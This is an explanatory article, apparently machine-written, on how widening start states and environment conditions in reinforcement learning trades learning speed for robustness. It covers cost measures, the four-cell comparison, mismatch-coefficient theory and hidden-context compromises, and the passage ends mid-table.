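# Wider training distributions in reinforcement learning: what they cost in learning speed and gain in robustness

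## What it means to widen training, and how its cost is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Roboticists use reinforcement learning to train controllers for walking, balancing and grasping. They usually train in a simulator first, because a simulated robot can fall repeatedly without being damaged.

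Widening training means varying the conditions in which an agent practises, for example by starting a robot in different postures or changing its weight and the floor's friction from one attempt to the next. Narrow training starts every attempt from nearly the same posture in one fixed environment. Wide training often takes more experience, but it also often produces controllers that keep working where narrowly trained ones fail. The extra experience needed, and any loss of skill at the original narrow task, depend on what the designers vary and how they measure these two effects.

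### The learning loop

Suppose a simulated two-legged robot has to walk forward. Its *state* is the set of numbers that determines what can happen next: joint angles, joint velocities, and the height and tilt of the torso. Fifty times a second, the agent picks an *action*, here a set of motor torques, and the simulator computes the next state. Each step gives a *reward*, such as the distance gained minus a penalty for energy use. An *episode* is one attempt, which ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps, and its *return* is the sum of its rewards. Many algorithms multiply rewards by increasing powers of a discount factor $\gamma$ just below one, so that later rewards count for less.

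The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. The *value function* of a policy gives the expected return from each state if the agent follows that policy from then on. Even under an excellent policy, a robot lying on its face is in a state of lower value than one that is upright and moving forward, because it has to get up before it can receive any reward.

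Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a set of lecture notes, writes the probability density of a whole episode as a product:

$$\rho_0(s_0)\times\pi(a_0\mid s_0)\times p(s_1\mid s_0,a_0)\times\pi(a_1\mid s_1)\times p(s_2\mid s_1,a_1)\times\cdots$$

Here $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$ are the successive states, and $a_0, a_1, \ldots$ are the actions taken in them. The simulator draws the first state from the start-state distribution $\rho_0$. The policy is $\pi$, and the rules of the environment are $p$, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Learning changes only $\pi$. The designer of the training sets $\rho_0$ and $p$, and can widen either one.

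### More start states, or more environments

Widening the start states changes $\rho_0$ but not the rules. In the PyBullet locomotion tasks, a common set of simulated walking robots, the simulator by default draws every joint angle uniformly from −0.1 to 0.1, so the robot starts each episode in almost the same pose. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, replaced that interval with a fraction $\kappa$ of each joint's full range. At $\kappa=1$ an episode may begin with the legs in any position the joints allow. The robot's mass, its motors and the floor don't change, so a given torque in a given posture has the same effect as before. Reda and colleagues found that broad starts slowed learning for most of their robots.

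Widening the environment conditions changes $p$. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) did this with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the default version, the torso density is 1,000 and the friction coefficient is 0.8. In the random version, the simulator draws a density between 750 and 1,250, a friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.1, and a new motor strength at every reset. The same torque in the same posture then produces a different movement depending on the draw.

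*Domain randomization* means training under conditions drawn at random from a chosen range. It is mainly used to prepare a policy trained in simulation for a real robot whose exact physics nobody knows. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) scaled body mass by a factor between 0.85 and 1.15 in their narrowest setting and between 0.5 and 1.8 in their widest. They varied damping, friction, motor strength and link length in the same way. Lee notes that designers also randomize sensor noise, delays and outside pushes. He warns that a very wide range can teach a policy to move cautiously even on the nominal robot, and that implausible combinations of parameters can teach it the wrong lessons. These warnings are design advice rather than measured results, and later experiments try to measure the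 drawbacks he describes.

One formula covers both kinds of widening. Write $c$ for the environment conditions, which stay fixed within an episode and may change between episodes. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call $c$ the context. For the walking robot it is a vector of masses and friction coefficients; for a video game it might be the number that generates the layout of a level. The agent then tries to maximize

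$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p(c)}\;\mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim\rho(s_0\mid c)}\big[V^{\pi}_{c}(s_0)\big]$$

where $V^{\pi}_{c}(s_0)$ is the value of start state $s_0$ under conditions $c$. Together $p(c)$ and $\rho(s_0\mid c)$ make up the *training distribution*. More start states means a wider $\rho$, and more environment conditions means a wider $p(c)$. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a single average of this kind for starting conditions, maps and object masses alike.

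The two expectations are formally almost interchangeable. Kirk and colleagues treat the context as part of an enlarged state, which makes $p(c)\,\rho(s_0\mid c)$ a single start-state distribution. But the value function also depends on $c$. Widening $\rho$ samples one value function at more points, whereas widening $p(c)$ averages over many value functions, one for every combination of floor and body. A single policy then has to perform well in all of these contexts, often without observing which one it is in. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) assumes that the agent observes neither the context nor the full state. This is realistic, because a robot on a wet floor gets no reading of the friction coefficient and has to infer it from how its feet slip.

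Widening the start states also differs in practice from widening the context, because the context cannot change during an episode. A robot that always starts upright will stumble, and so reach some of the sprawled postures that a wide start-state distribution would have supplied directly. But a robot that always trains at friction 0.8 never experiences friction 0.3, however long it trains. Exploration from narrow starts can therefore increase *state coverage*, the share of possible states that a policy has encountered in training or can act well in, but it cannot provide experience of other environment conditions.

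### PPO, SAC, TD3 and TD-MPC2

Four algorithms recur in the experiments, and they differ chiefly in what they do with old experience.

An *on-policy* algorithm learns only from episodes that its current policy has just produced. PPO (proximal policy optimization) collects a batch of episodes, makes a few passes over it to raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, and then discards it. During these passes, PPO clips its objective so that large policy changes bring no further gain.

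An *off-policy* algorithm stores past steps in a replay buffer and keeps learning from them after the policy has changed. SAC (soft actor-critic) and TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) are both off-policy, and they train a *critic*, a second network that estimates returns, to guide the policy. SAC adds a bonus for randomness in the choice of actions, which encourages exploration. TD3's policy maps each state to one action.

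A *model-based* algorithm also learns to predict how the environment will respond to its actions. TD-MPC2 uses its learned model to plan a few steps ahead before each action.

*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) calls PPO the de facto standard for policies that move from simulation to hardware, and often the only algorithm that the widely used training frameworks support. PPO became the standard because it runs easily on thousands of simulated robots at once. The paper is part of recent work that gets off-policy algorithms to do the same, which matters for any comparison of training time.

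### Three measures of cost

The *nominal task* is the narrow version of a task, with default start states and conditions. Suppose we train the walking robot once on the nominal task and once on a wider version, and we want to know how much the widening slowed learning.

Three measures can compare a run trained on a wider distribution with one trained on a narrower distribution. The first is the number of simulator steps each run needs to reach a threshold, such as a return of 2,000 on the nominal task. An algorithm that needs few steps has high *sample efficiency*. The second is each run's final return on the nominal task after the same training budget. This measure detects a permanent loss of skill, which a count of steps to a modest threshold would miss. The third is the wall-clock time to the threshold, which is often what an engineer with a deadline cares about.

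The invented figures below show how the measures can disagree.

| Training run | Interactions to reach 2,000 | Final nominal return | Time to reach 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow starts, SAC, one simulated robot | 1 million | 2,400 | 3 hours |
| Broad starts, SAC, one simulated robot | 3 million | 2,600 | 9 hours |
| Broad starts, PPO, 2,000 simulated robots | 60 million | 2,300 | 20 minutes |

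The narrow SAC run used the fewest interactions, the broad SAC run reached the highest final return, and the PPO run took the least time. The two SAC runs differ only in the width of their starts, and the broad one took three times as many steps and three times as many hours. Comparing only the hours in the first and last rows would wrongly suggest that broad starts speed training up ninefold.

The arithmetic behind this is simple. *FlashSAC* (2026) splits training time into environment interaction time (physics simulation and replay-buffer operations) and algorithm update time (running the policy network and updating the parameters). Averaged per interaction, that gives

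$$T\approx N\,(t_{\text{env}}+t_{\text{update}})$$

for $N$ interactions. If the algorithm and the machine stay the same, widening mostly changes $N$, and time rises in proportion. Parallel simulation shrinks the bracket, sometimes by a factor of hundreds, and then a method can waste interactions and still finish early.

Hamed and colleagues observed this reversal when they trained PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 on 18 simulated control problems. SAC and TD-MPC2 generally needed fewer interactions, but PPO often reached strong performance in less wall-clock time. However, PPO used 2,048 parallel environments and the other two used one each, so the result compares customary set-ups more than algorithms. The time curves also highlight the best of six runs, while the interaction curves show the mean of all six. These differences make the size of the reversal hard to judge, though the reversal itself is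 believable.

*Accelerating Visual-Policy Learning through Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2025) presents an on-policy method that needed about as many interactions as its rivals but took less wall-clock time and reached a higher final return. It had no clear advantage in interactions because it discarded its samples after every iteration, while its rivals could reuse old experience from replay buffers.

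Even a count of interactions can mislead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, points out that a method may look sample-efficient only because its simulator is simplified. It also warns against reporting the number of parameter updates alone, since PPO uses each batch for a few passes and SAC may draw on the same stored step many times. The measured slowdown also depends on the return chosen as the threshold. If the two learning curves cross, the wide run may reach a return of 1,000 later than the narrow run but reach 2,300 sooner, so no single number describes the slowdown.

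### The four-cell comparison

All three measures above use the nominal task as the test. Many published comparisons instead score each policy on its own training distribution, so the broad policy is tested under harder conditions than the narrow one.

If half the test episodes begin with the walking robot sprawled on the floor, the average return will fall even for the best possible policy, because getting up takes time that earns no reward. A lower score therefore doesn't necessarily mean the policy learned less in training. A learning curve has the same flaw when it plots returns from the run's own training episodes. It may flatten out early because the highest achievable return is lower.

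The remedy is to train a narrow policy and a broad policy and test each on both distributions, which gives four results. The example below compares two hypothetical outcomes for the broad policy with the same narrow policy.

| Policy | Tested on narrow starts | Tested on broad starts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained narrow | 2,400 | 900 |
| Trained broad, outcome A | 2,350 | 1,700 |
| Trained broad, outcome B | 1,800 | 1,700 |

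Comparing each policy on its home ground gives 2,400 against 1,700 in both outcomes, an apparent loss of 700. Write $J_N$ and $J_B$ for average return on the narrow and broad tests, and $\pi_N$ and $\pi_B$ for the two policies. The apparent loss then splits into two parts:

$$J_N(\pi_N)-J_B(\pi_B)=\underbrace{\big[J_N(\pi_N)-J_N(\pi_B)\big]}_{\text{loss on the nominal task}}+\underbrace{\big[J_N(\pi_B)-J_B(\pi_B)\big]}_{\text{harder test}}$$

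In outcome A, the broad policy loses 50 points of nominal skill, and the harder test accounts for the other 650. In outcome B, it loses 600, and the test accounts for 100. Only the cell "trained broad, tested narrow" shows whether the gain in robustness came with a small or a large loss of nominal skill. The right-hand column shows *robustness*, meaning how well a policy keeps its performance away from the nominal task, and there the broad policy leads by 800 points in both outcomes.

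Studies often omit the return of a broadly trained policy on the nominal task. The table in which Reda and colleagues test for generalization reports the other three combinations of narrow and broad training and testing but not this one, so it doesn't show how much of the lower return after broad training is a real loss. Packer and colleagues designed a fuller comparison, with training and testing on all nine pairings of the default, random and extreme versions of each environment. But their three headline scores leave out policies trained on random conditions and tested on the default ones. In a footnote, they report that these policies sometimes did better on the default environment than policies trained on it. Their explanation is that variation can stabilize training enough for the algorithm to find a better policy. Broad training can therefore improve performance on the nominal task,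 so experimenters have to measure its effect there instead of assuming a loss.

Changing the environment conditions also complicates measurement, because it can change the reward as well as the difficulty. A HalfCheetah with a heavier torso uses more energy and so earns less reward for the same walk. Packer and colleagues therefore counted successes instead, which for this robot meant walking 20 metres. Unlike return, a success rate can be compared across bodies and floors, but it hides any loss of performance short of failure. A policy that covers the 20 metres slowly and clumsily counts the same as one that runs them.

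Some researchers use the *generalization gap*, a policy's return on its training conditions minus its return on the test conditions. Kirk and colleagues accept it as a supplement to test performance but advise against relying on it alone. The gap can mislead because the test set may be easier or harder than the training set, and because a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero.

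## Theory of start states: why a wider range can speed learning up or slow it down

Starting an agent from a wider range of states puts it in places it would rarely reach by itself. This speeds learning up if the agent needs to learn to act well there, and slows it down otherwise. For simple agents, both effects follow from theorems that go back to a 2002 paper on why trial-and-error learning gets stuck. The environment conditions stay fixed throughout this section.

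### The performance difference lemma

The theory starts from an equation that compares two policies. It uses two quantities. The *advantage* $A^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the change in expected return if the agent takes action $a$ once in state $s$ and then goes back to policy $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ all along. The *visitation distribution* $d^{\pi}_{s_0}$ gives the share of time that $\pi$ spends in each state after starting in $s_0$, with later steps counting for less:

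$$d^{\pi}_{s_0}(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(s_t=s\mid s_0)$$

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for any two policies $\tilde\pi$ and $\pi$,

$$V^{\tilde\pi}(s_0)=V^{\pi}(s_0)+\sum_{s}\frac{d^{\tilde\pi}_{s_0}(s)}{1-\gamma}\sum_{a}\tilde\pi(a\mid s)\,A^{\pi}(s,a)$$

This is the performance difference lemma. The improvement of $\tilde\pi$ over $\pi$ is the sum, over the states $\tilde\pi$ visits, of how much its action gains over what $\pi$ would have done there. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ turns the average gain per step into a total.

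The proof switches from $\pi$ to $\tilde\pi$ one decision at a time, using a policy that follows $\tilde\pi$ for the first $t$ steps and $\pi$ from then on. Raising $t$ by one replaces a single decision, which changes the expected return by the discounted advantage of that decision. As $t$ goes from zero to infinity, $\pi$ turns into $\tilde\pi$, so these changes add up to the difference in expected return between the two policies.

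Now let $\tilde\pi$ be the best policy, $\pi^*$. The current policy's shortfall is then, by the lemma, an average of advantages over the states that *the best policy* visits. But an agent that learns from its own episodes sees the states that *its current policy* visits. If the two sets of states barely overlap, the agent may find almost no possible improvements in its own data even though its policy is still far from optimal.

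One of Kakade and Langford's two small examples is a row of states with the goal at the right-hand end. Two of the three actions move the agent left and one moves it right. With 50 states, an agent that starts at the far left and acts at random needs about $10^{15}$ steps on average to reach the goal. Until it gets there, any sensible estimate of the policy gradient is zero.

The other example has only two states, $i$ and $j$, with a separate table entry for every action in each. The agent at first spends 20% of its time in $j$. As it learns to collect reward by staying in $i$, it visits $j$ less and less, eventually as little as $10^{-7}$ of the time. It then has almost no data for learning what to do in $j$, and its average reward stays flat for millions of steps.

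Their remedy was a *restart distribution* $\mu$, a designer-chosen distribution over states from which training episodes can begin. If $\mu$ is fairly uniform, the agent keeps getting data from states that its current policy would rarely reach. Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, looks for a policy with large advantages on the states reached from $\mu$. It then mixes a small amount of that policy into the current one, because switching completely based on imperfect estimates can make performance worse.

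Write $\rho$ for the start-state distribution that the designer cares about, such as the robot standing upright. Suppose training stops once no policy has an average advantage above $\varepsilon$ on the states visited from $\mu$. Then

$$V^{\pi^*}(\rho)-V^{\pi}(\rho)\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_s\frac{d^{\pi^*}_{\rho}(s)}{\mu(s)}$$

The fraction on the right accounts for learning in one set of states and performing in another. A remaining error that is small on average over the training states may be concentrated in the states where the best policy spends its time, and the fraction limits how much larger the error can then become.

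### The distribution mismatch coefficient

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, call this ratio the *distribution mismatch coefficient*:

$$\left\|\frac{d^{\pi^*}_{\rho}}{\mu}\right\|_\infty=\max_s\frac{d^{\pi^*}_{\rho}(s)}{\mu(s)}$$

If the best policy spends 20% of its time in some state and 2% of training episodes start there, the ratio for that state is 10. The coefficient is the largest such ratio over all states. It is infinite if the best policy visits a state where training never starts.

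Agarwal and colleagues used it to bound the training time of a basic policy gradient method, which repeatedly nudges the action probabilities in the direction that most increases return. Write $D$ for the coefficient. With $|\mathcal S|$ states, $|\mathcal A|$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the method finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best once the number of updates exceeds

$$D^2\cdot\frac{64\,\gamma}{\epsilon^2\,(1-\gamma)^6}\cdot|\mathcal A|\,|\mathcal S|$$

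The bound grows with the square of the coefficient, so a tenfold larger coefficient raises the bound a hundredfold. The guarantee also holds for every test distribution $\rho$, each with its own coefficient. A single run with broad starts can therefore have a finite guarantee on both the narrow and the broad test. If a run uses only one start state, the coefficient is infinite for any test where the best policy must visit other states.

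A good $\mu$ covers the states that the *best policy* visits, so the widest possible range of starts is not necessarily best. If only a fraction $q$ of training starts fall in those states, the coefficient is at least $1/q$, because the best policy's visit probabilities there sum to 1 while the training starts' probabilities sum to only $q$. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (Xiao, 2022) notes that uniform starts keep the coefficient at or below $|\mathcal S|$, the number of states. That bound is small for a small maze, but for a robot with twelve joints, dividing each joint's range into ten intervals already gives $10^{12}$ postures, before counting velocities.

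Ideally, training would start in the states that the best policy visits, in the same proportions, which brings the coefficient down to 1. The designer doesn't have the best policy yet, but rough knowledge can help, and Kakade and Langford suggested using prior knowledge of where a good policy goes. *R×R* (2024) describes a method that gets this knowledge from a planner. The planner grows a tree of reachable states, and the method keeps only the states on paths relevant to the task and draws training starts uniformly from them.

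### A ten-step lock

A combination lock problem shows both the gain and the waste from a wider range of start states. The lock has ten states in a row, with two actions in each. The wrong action ends the episode, and the right one moves the agent to the next state or, from the tenth, opens the lock. The agent earns a reward only for opening the lock.

From the first state, a random policy must guess right ten times running, so it succeeds with probability $1/2^{10}=1/1024$. Now draw the start uniformly from the ten lock states. Starting in the last state requires one correct guess, starting in the one before it requires two, and so on, which gives

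$$\frac{1}{10}\left(\frac12+\frac14+\cdots+\frac1{1024}\right)\approx 0.1$$

Success is now about a hundred times more likely. If we then add 90 dead states, from which no action leads to the lock, and draw starts uniformly from all 100 states, nine starts in ten cannot succeed and the chance of success falls to about 0.01.

The mismatch coefficient shows the same pattern. Starting from the first lock state, the best policy passes through each of the ten states once, so it spends a tenth of its steps in each. When training starts are spread evenly over the ten lock states, $\mu$ is also a tenth in each state and the coefficient is 1. With 100 equally likely starts, $\mu$ is a hundredth in each lock state and the coefficient is 10. If training starts only in the first state, $\mu$ is zero in the other nine and the coefficient is infinite.

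But the chance of a first success overstates the benefit of broad starts. Half of the first successes from the ten lock states come from starts in the last one, which teach the agent only one correct action, while a success from the first state teaches it the whole combination. Suppose an agent guesses at random when it doesn't know the correct action and repeats any action that has ever been part of a successful episode. Suppose also that an episode in a dead state runs for ten steps before it times out. The expected number of steps needed to learn the whole combination is then as follows.

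| Training starts | Mismatch coefficient | Episodes needed | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lock state only | infinite | 1,024 | about 2,050 |
| All 10 lock states | 1 | about 68 | under 700 |
| 10 lock states and 90 dead states | 10 | about 680 | over 6,000 |

When starts are spread over the lock alone, the agent learns the last action early and works back towards the first. Training robots backwards from the goal relies on the same effect. When starts also include the dead states, the agent still needs fewer *episodes* than with the single start, but about three times as many *steps*, because failures take longer in the dead states than in the lock.

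How hard it is to learn from a single start also depends on the agent. An agent that remembers which action ended the episode, and tries the other one next time, opens the lock within 11 episodes even if it always starts in the first state. Agarwal and colleagues make the same point about a similar chain of states, where the gradient shrinks exponentially with the chain's length. A policy gradient method therefore gets almost no signal to learn from, while algorithms that deliberately explore, such as E³ and R-MAX, solve the chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially. Wide starts partly make up for weak exploration, so they should help least when the agent already explores well.

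### Why wider starts slow learning

The dead states are only one source of slowing. There are three others, and the evidence for them varies from simple arithmetic to guesswork.

With a fixed number of episodes, a wider range of start states leaves fewer samples for each region of states. If 10,000 episodes all start near one posture, the agent sees what happens from there 10,000 times. If the starts are spread evenly over 100 distinct regions, each region gets 100 samples, at least until the agent's own movements carry it from one region to another. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so the estimate for each region becomes ten times noisier. The same effect appears in Agarwal and colleagues' formula for the policy gradient, where the update at each state is proportional to how often training visits that state. A rarely visited state therefore has,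 in effect, a lower learning rate.

This dilution is certain if nothing learned in one region helps in another. Neural networks do carry learning across regions, so a robot that has learned to balance with its knees slightly bent probably doesn't need to start again for knees bent a bit further. How much this offsets the dilution has to be found by experiment. *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in training several policies in parallel: diverse policies cover more states, but too much diversity leaves fewer samples of each kind and weakens the averaging that makes parallel simulation useful.

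Spreading samples evenly can still be sensible. *Finite-Time Analysis of the Natural Policy Gradient in Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2026) analyses training that starts at a random time step of the task, so that every step gets some data whatever the current policy does. The paper's bound worsens in proportion to one over the smallest probability given to any step, and choosing the step uniformly makes that probability as large as possible. The paper presents uniform starts as protection against the worst case and doesn't claim that they suit every task best.

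In the lock example, unrecoverable and irrelevant starts slow learning. Training from a start from which no action can ever earn reward is wasted, and the $1/q$ rule gives a lower bound on how much such starts worsen the coefficient. Many starts in a broad distribution are harder to classify. A robot lying on its back may be able to get up, yet the best policy from a standing start never ends up there. The extra time spent learning to get up adds nothing to the nominal return, but it teaches a skill that improves results on a robustness test with sprawled starts.

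Sending an agent back to a narrow start can speed learning up. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) interrupts training at random moments and returns the agent to the start. This shortens the remaining search if the agent had wandered away from the goal and lengthens it if the agent had been getting closer. The average effect depends on the environment and on how often the agent is reset. Resets can make learning faster or slower only by changing which states the agent visits, since they don't directly change any learned values.

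The next possible source, noisier gradients, is much less secure. *Divide-and-Conquer Reinforcement Learning* (2017) states that highly random starts produce high-variance gradient estimates, which hamper learning. The proposed cure is to cut the start states into slices, train a separate policy on each slice, and merge the results into one. Part of the reasoning is sound. The variance of the return $G$ over episodes splits into two terms:

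$$\mathrm{Var}(G)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(G\mid s_0)\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[G\mid s_0]\big)$$

The right-hand term is zero with a single start state and positive when some starts are better than others. The left-hand term can rise or fall, and learning depends on the noise relative to the signal. In the lock, with a reward of 1 for opening it, moving from a single start to ten lock starts raises the variance of the return from about 0.001 to 0.09, but the standard deviation falls from 32 times the average return to 3 times. The single start has low variance because nearly every episode returns zero, and the agent learns nothing from those episodes.

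About a quarter of the variance with ten lock starts comes from differences between the starts. An algorithm can remove much of this by comparing each episode's return with the expected return from its start state, as PPO does with its learned value function. *Exploring Restart Distributions* (2018) makes the opposite claim to *Divide-and-Conquer*: restarting from states the agent has already met reduces gradient variance by supplying more samples from them. The two claims don't strictly conflict, because the restarts differ, but they rule out a general law that wider starts mean noisier gradients. Gradient noise remains a conjectured explanation for slow learning with broad starts, to be checked task by task.

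The last source is *interference*. A network uses the same parameters in all states, so an update that improves its behaviour in one state may worsen it in another. *Ray Interference* (2019) analyses this in a problem small enough to solve by hand, where an agent sees one of several contexts and has to pick the matching action. Its score for each action is the sum of a term specific to the context and a term shared by all contexts. Learning action 1 in context 1 also raises the shared term for action 1, which makes action 1 more likely in context 2, where it is wrong. The paper measures interference by the cosine of the angle between the gradients for the two contexts, which is negative if learning one hinders the other and positive if it helps.

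For larger networks, the evidence comes from experiments. *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an environment with two rooms that need opposite behaviour. DQN, which trains a network to estimate the value of each action, mastered the first room and then lost that skill completely while learning the second. A learner with separate features for each room kept its skill in both. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found weak interference in value-based networks, whose updates resembled edits to a lookup table. In networks trained with policy gradients, an update for one state affected other states much more.

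These results are hard to combine into one prediction. The 2022 finding suggests that DQN, as a value-based method, should have been fairly safe from interference, but the two rooms were designed to conflict. The finding also suggests that PPO is more prone to interference than DQN, although the same strong links between states could make PPO better at transferring a skill from one start state to another. Interference is proved in the small problem and observed in networks. It could plausibly account for much of the slowing when a walking robot starts in varied postures, but these results don't establish that it does.

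### One policy for every start

Widening the range of start states can slow learning, but it doesn't lower the best attainable performance on the nominal task if the agent observes the full state and its network can represent any policy. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 1959 theorem of Bellman and Dreyfus showing that a single policy is optimal from every start state.

The best way to continue from a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. Suppose one policy is best from a standing start and another is best from lying down, and both lead through the same crouch. Whatever earns the most reward from the crouch onwards is best for both, so they can share it. If their paths never cross, they concern different states, and one policy can include both. Choosing the best action separately in every state therefore produces a policy that no other policy can beat from any state. The start-state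 distribution only changes how much each state's value counts in the average, and Xiao points out that the optimal policy doesn't depend on this distribution.

In the four-cell comparison, a broadly trained policy can therefore, in principle, match the narrowly trained one on the narrow test. If it does worse, either training was unfinished, the algorithm got stuck, or the theorem's conditions did not hold.

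One such condition is capacity. Kakade and Langford warn that within a restricted class of policies, the best policy under $\mu$ may do badly from the starts that matter. Suppose there are two states, and the policy must choose the same action in both. Going left gives a reward of 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and going right gives the reverse. If every episode starts in the first state, training picks left and the return is 1. If nine starts in ten are in the second state, training picks right, and the return from the first state drops to 0. Real networks are far less restricted, but a small one that has to handle walking, falling and getting up may face similar but milder compromises.

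The other condition is that the agent can observe the full state. Hidden environment conditions violate this, and the performance loss they cause can remain however long the agent trains. Varying the start state doesn't by itself cause this loss if the agent's sensors reveal the state.

### How far the bounds reach

The theorems explain the direction of the effects much better than their size. For a task with ten states, two actions and $\gamma=0.9$, Agarwal and colleagues' bound for coming within 0.1 of the best return is about $10^{11}$ updates, even with a perfect mismatch coefficient of 1. Learning the ten-step lock took 68 episodes. An upper bound guarantees that training will finish within that many updates, but it may finish much sooner.

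How much the starts matter also depends on which bound is used. In the same paper, Agarwal and colleagues show that the *natural policy gradient*, which rescales each update to undo the effect of how often training visits a state, needs at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon)$ updates. This bound doesn't include the mismatch coefficient, and for the same small task it comes to 2,000 updates. However, it assumes exact gradients, which require knowing the advantages even in states that the agent hardly ever visits. When the agent has to estimate the advantages from samples with a limited set of policies, the bound depends on coverage again.

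Xiao improved the bound for the basic method by a factor of $1/\epsilon$ and another of $1/(1-\gamma)$ without changing the algorithm, so the size of such a bound depends partly on how good the proof is. In Xiao's estimate of the number of *samples* needed by a related family of methods, the coefficient is cubed instead of squared. These exponents don't show that training with a tenfold mismatch takes a hundred or a thousand times longer.

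A more exact calculation makes the point from the other side. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, worked out how fast the remaining error shrinks late in training, for a policy with a separate table entry for each state and action. In a task that never ends, and with exact updates, the shortfall after $t$ updates of size $\eta$ approaches

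$$\frac{(|\mathcal A|-1)\,|\mathcal S|}{(1-\gamma)\,\eta\,|\mathcal A|}\cdot\frac1t$$

when measured on the training starts. The start-state distribution doesn't appear in this expression, provided every state has some chance of being a start. Rare states improve slowly, but they also count for little in the average, and the two effects cancel. In this idealised setting, any large advantage or penalty from the choice of starts has to come earlier in training.

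Wang and colleagues also describe how the algorithms people use differ from the theory. The theory gives less weight to later steps of an episode, according to the discount factor $\gamma$. PPO and similar methods usually sample all stored steps equally, so their updates follow a somewhat different direction from the one in the theorems. This difference shrinks as $\gamma$ approaches one, and it can speed up or slow down the last stage of learning.

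Most of these results concern tables with one entry per state. With a limited class of policies, good coverage alone may not be enough. In *Variance-Reduced Conservative Policy Iteration*, Agarwal, Bullins and Singh (2022) count samples instead of updates. They show that when the mismatch coefficient is finite, the number of samples needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^3$, down from $1/\varepsilon^4$ for Kakade and Langford's algorithm. But their guarantee includes an extra error that is zero only if the class is *complete*, meaning that switching any policy in the class to the best action in every state gives a policy that is also in the class. The mismatch coefficient multiplies this error too.

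Two papers suggest that a better algorithm may not remove the need for completeness. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines a classical method that learns the last step of a task first and works backwards. If the class contains the best policy but isn't complete, the number of samples this method needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves an exponential lower bound for a wide range of algorithms when the class may lack the best policy, even if the training starts cover the relevant states well.

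*The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* (Li, 2026) closes most of the remaining gap with a harder lock. Under any policy, the probability of visiting a state is at most four times the probability of starting there, and the policy class contains the best policy. Yet every deterministic algorithm that picks a policy from the class needs exponentially many episodes on some version of the lock. The lock is hard partly because the agent almost never sees the same observation twice, so it can't recognise where it is. It is also hard because starting partway through gives no usable signal unless the agent guesses the entire remaining sequence correctly, so the agent can't learn the sequence backwards from the end. A stronger kind of coverage, which applies to every transition, reduces the growth from exponential in the task length $H$ to exponential in $\sqrt H$.

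Li obtained these results with the language model GPT 5.6 Pro, and the paper only sketches the proofs of its lower bounds, so the results deserve a little more caution than the older theorems. Li's results also describe the worst case. A robot's sensors give similar readings in similar postures, and a partial recovery from a stumble usually earns some reward, so walking looks much more like the friendly lock than like Li's. Only training runs can measure how much broad starts slow a walking robot's learning.

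## Theory of varied environments: what one policy for many conditions gives up

An agent that observes its full state can learn a single policy that is best from every starting state. When environment conditions vary and the agent can't observe them, there may be no single policy that is best in all of them. For example, a long stride may be a robot's best action on a dry floor and its worst on a wet floor, even from the same posture. A robot that can't tell the floors apart has to compromise, however long it trains.

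### One policy against many specialists

Let $V^{\pi}_c$ be the return of policy $\pi$ under conditions $c$, averaged over the start states. Under any given conditions, no policy can beat the specialist, meaning the policy that is best for exactly those conditions. Averaging over the conditions preserves this inequality, so it also holds for the policy with the highest average:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[V^{\pi}_{c}\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}_{c}\Big]$$

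The left-hand side is the best average return that one policy can achieve across all conditions. The right-hand side is the average return from using a different specialist policy for each draw of $c$.

The two sides are equal if the same policy is best under all the conditions, which is roughly true when a robot's weight varies by one percent. They are also equal if the agent observes $c$, because a single policy can then act as the right specialist for each $c$. Otherwise, the difference between the two sides is the average performance lost by not knowing $c$.

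### Two hidden environments

Suppose each episode takes place in environment A or environment B, with equal probability, and lasts ten steps. At every step the agent picks one of three actions. Action $a$ gives a reward of 10 in A and 0 in B, action $b$ gives 0 in A and 10 in B, and action $c$ gives 7 in both. The agent sees its rewards but not which environment it is in.

A memoryless policy can't react to the rewards it has received. Actions $a$ and $b$ each yield 5 on average and action $c$ yields 7, so the best memoryless policy always chooses $c$ and collects a total of 70. A policy with memory can try $a$ once. If $a$ yields 10, the policy keeps choosing it and ends with 100. If $a$ yields nothing, the policy switches to $b$ and ends with 90.

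| Policy | Return in A | Return in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only in A | 100 | 0 | 50 |
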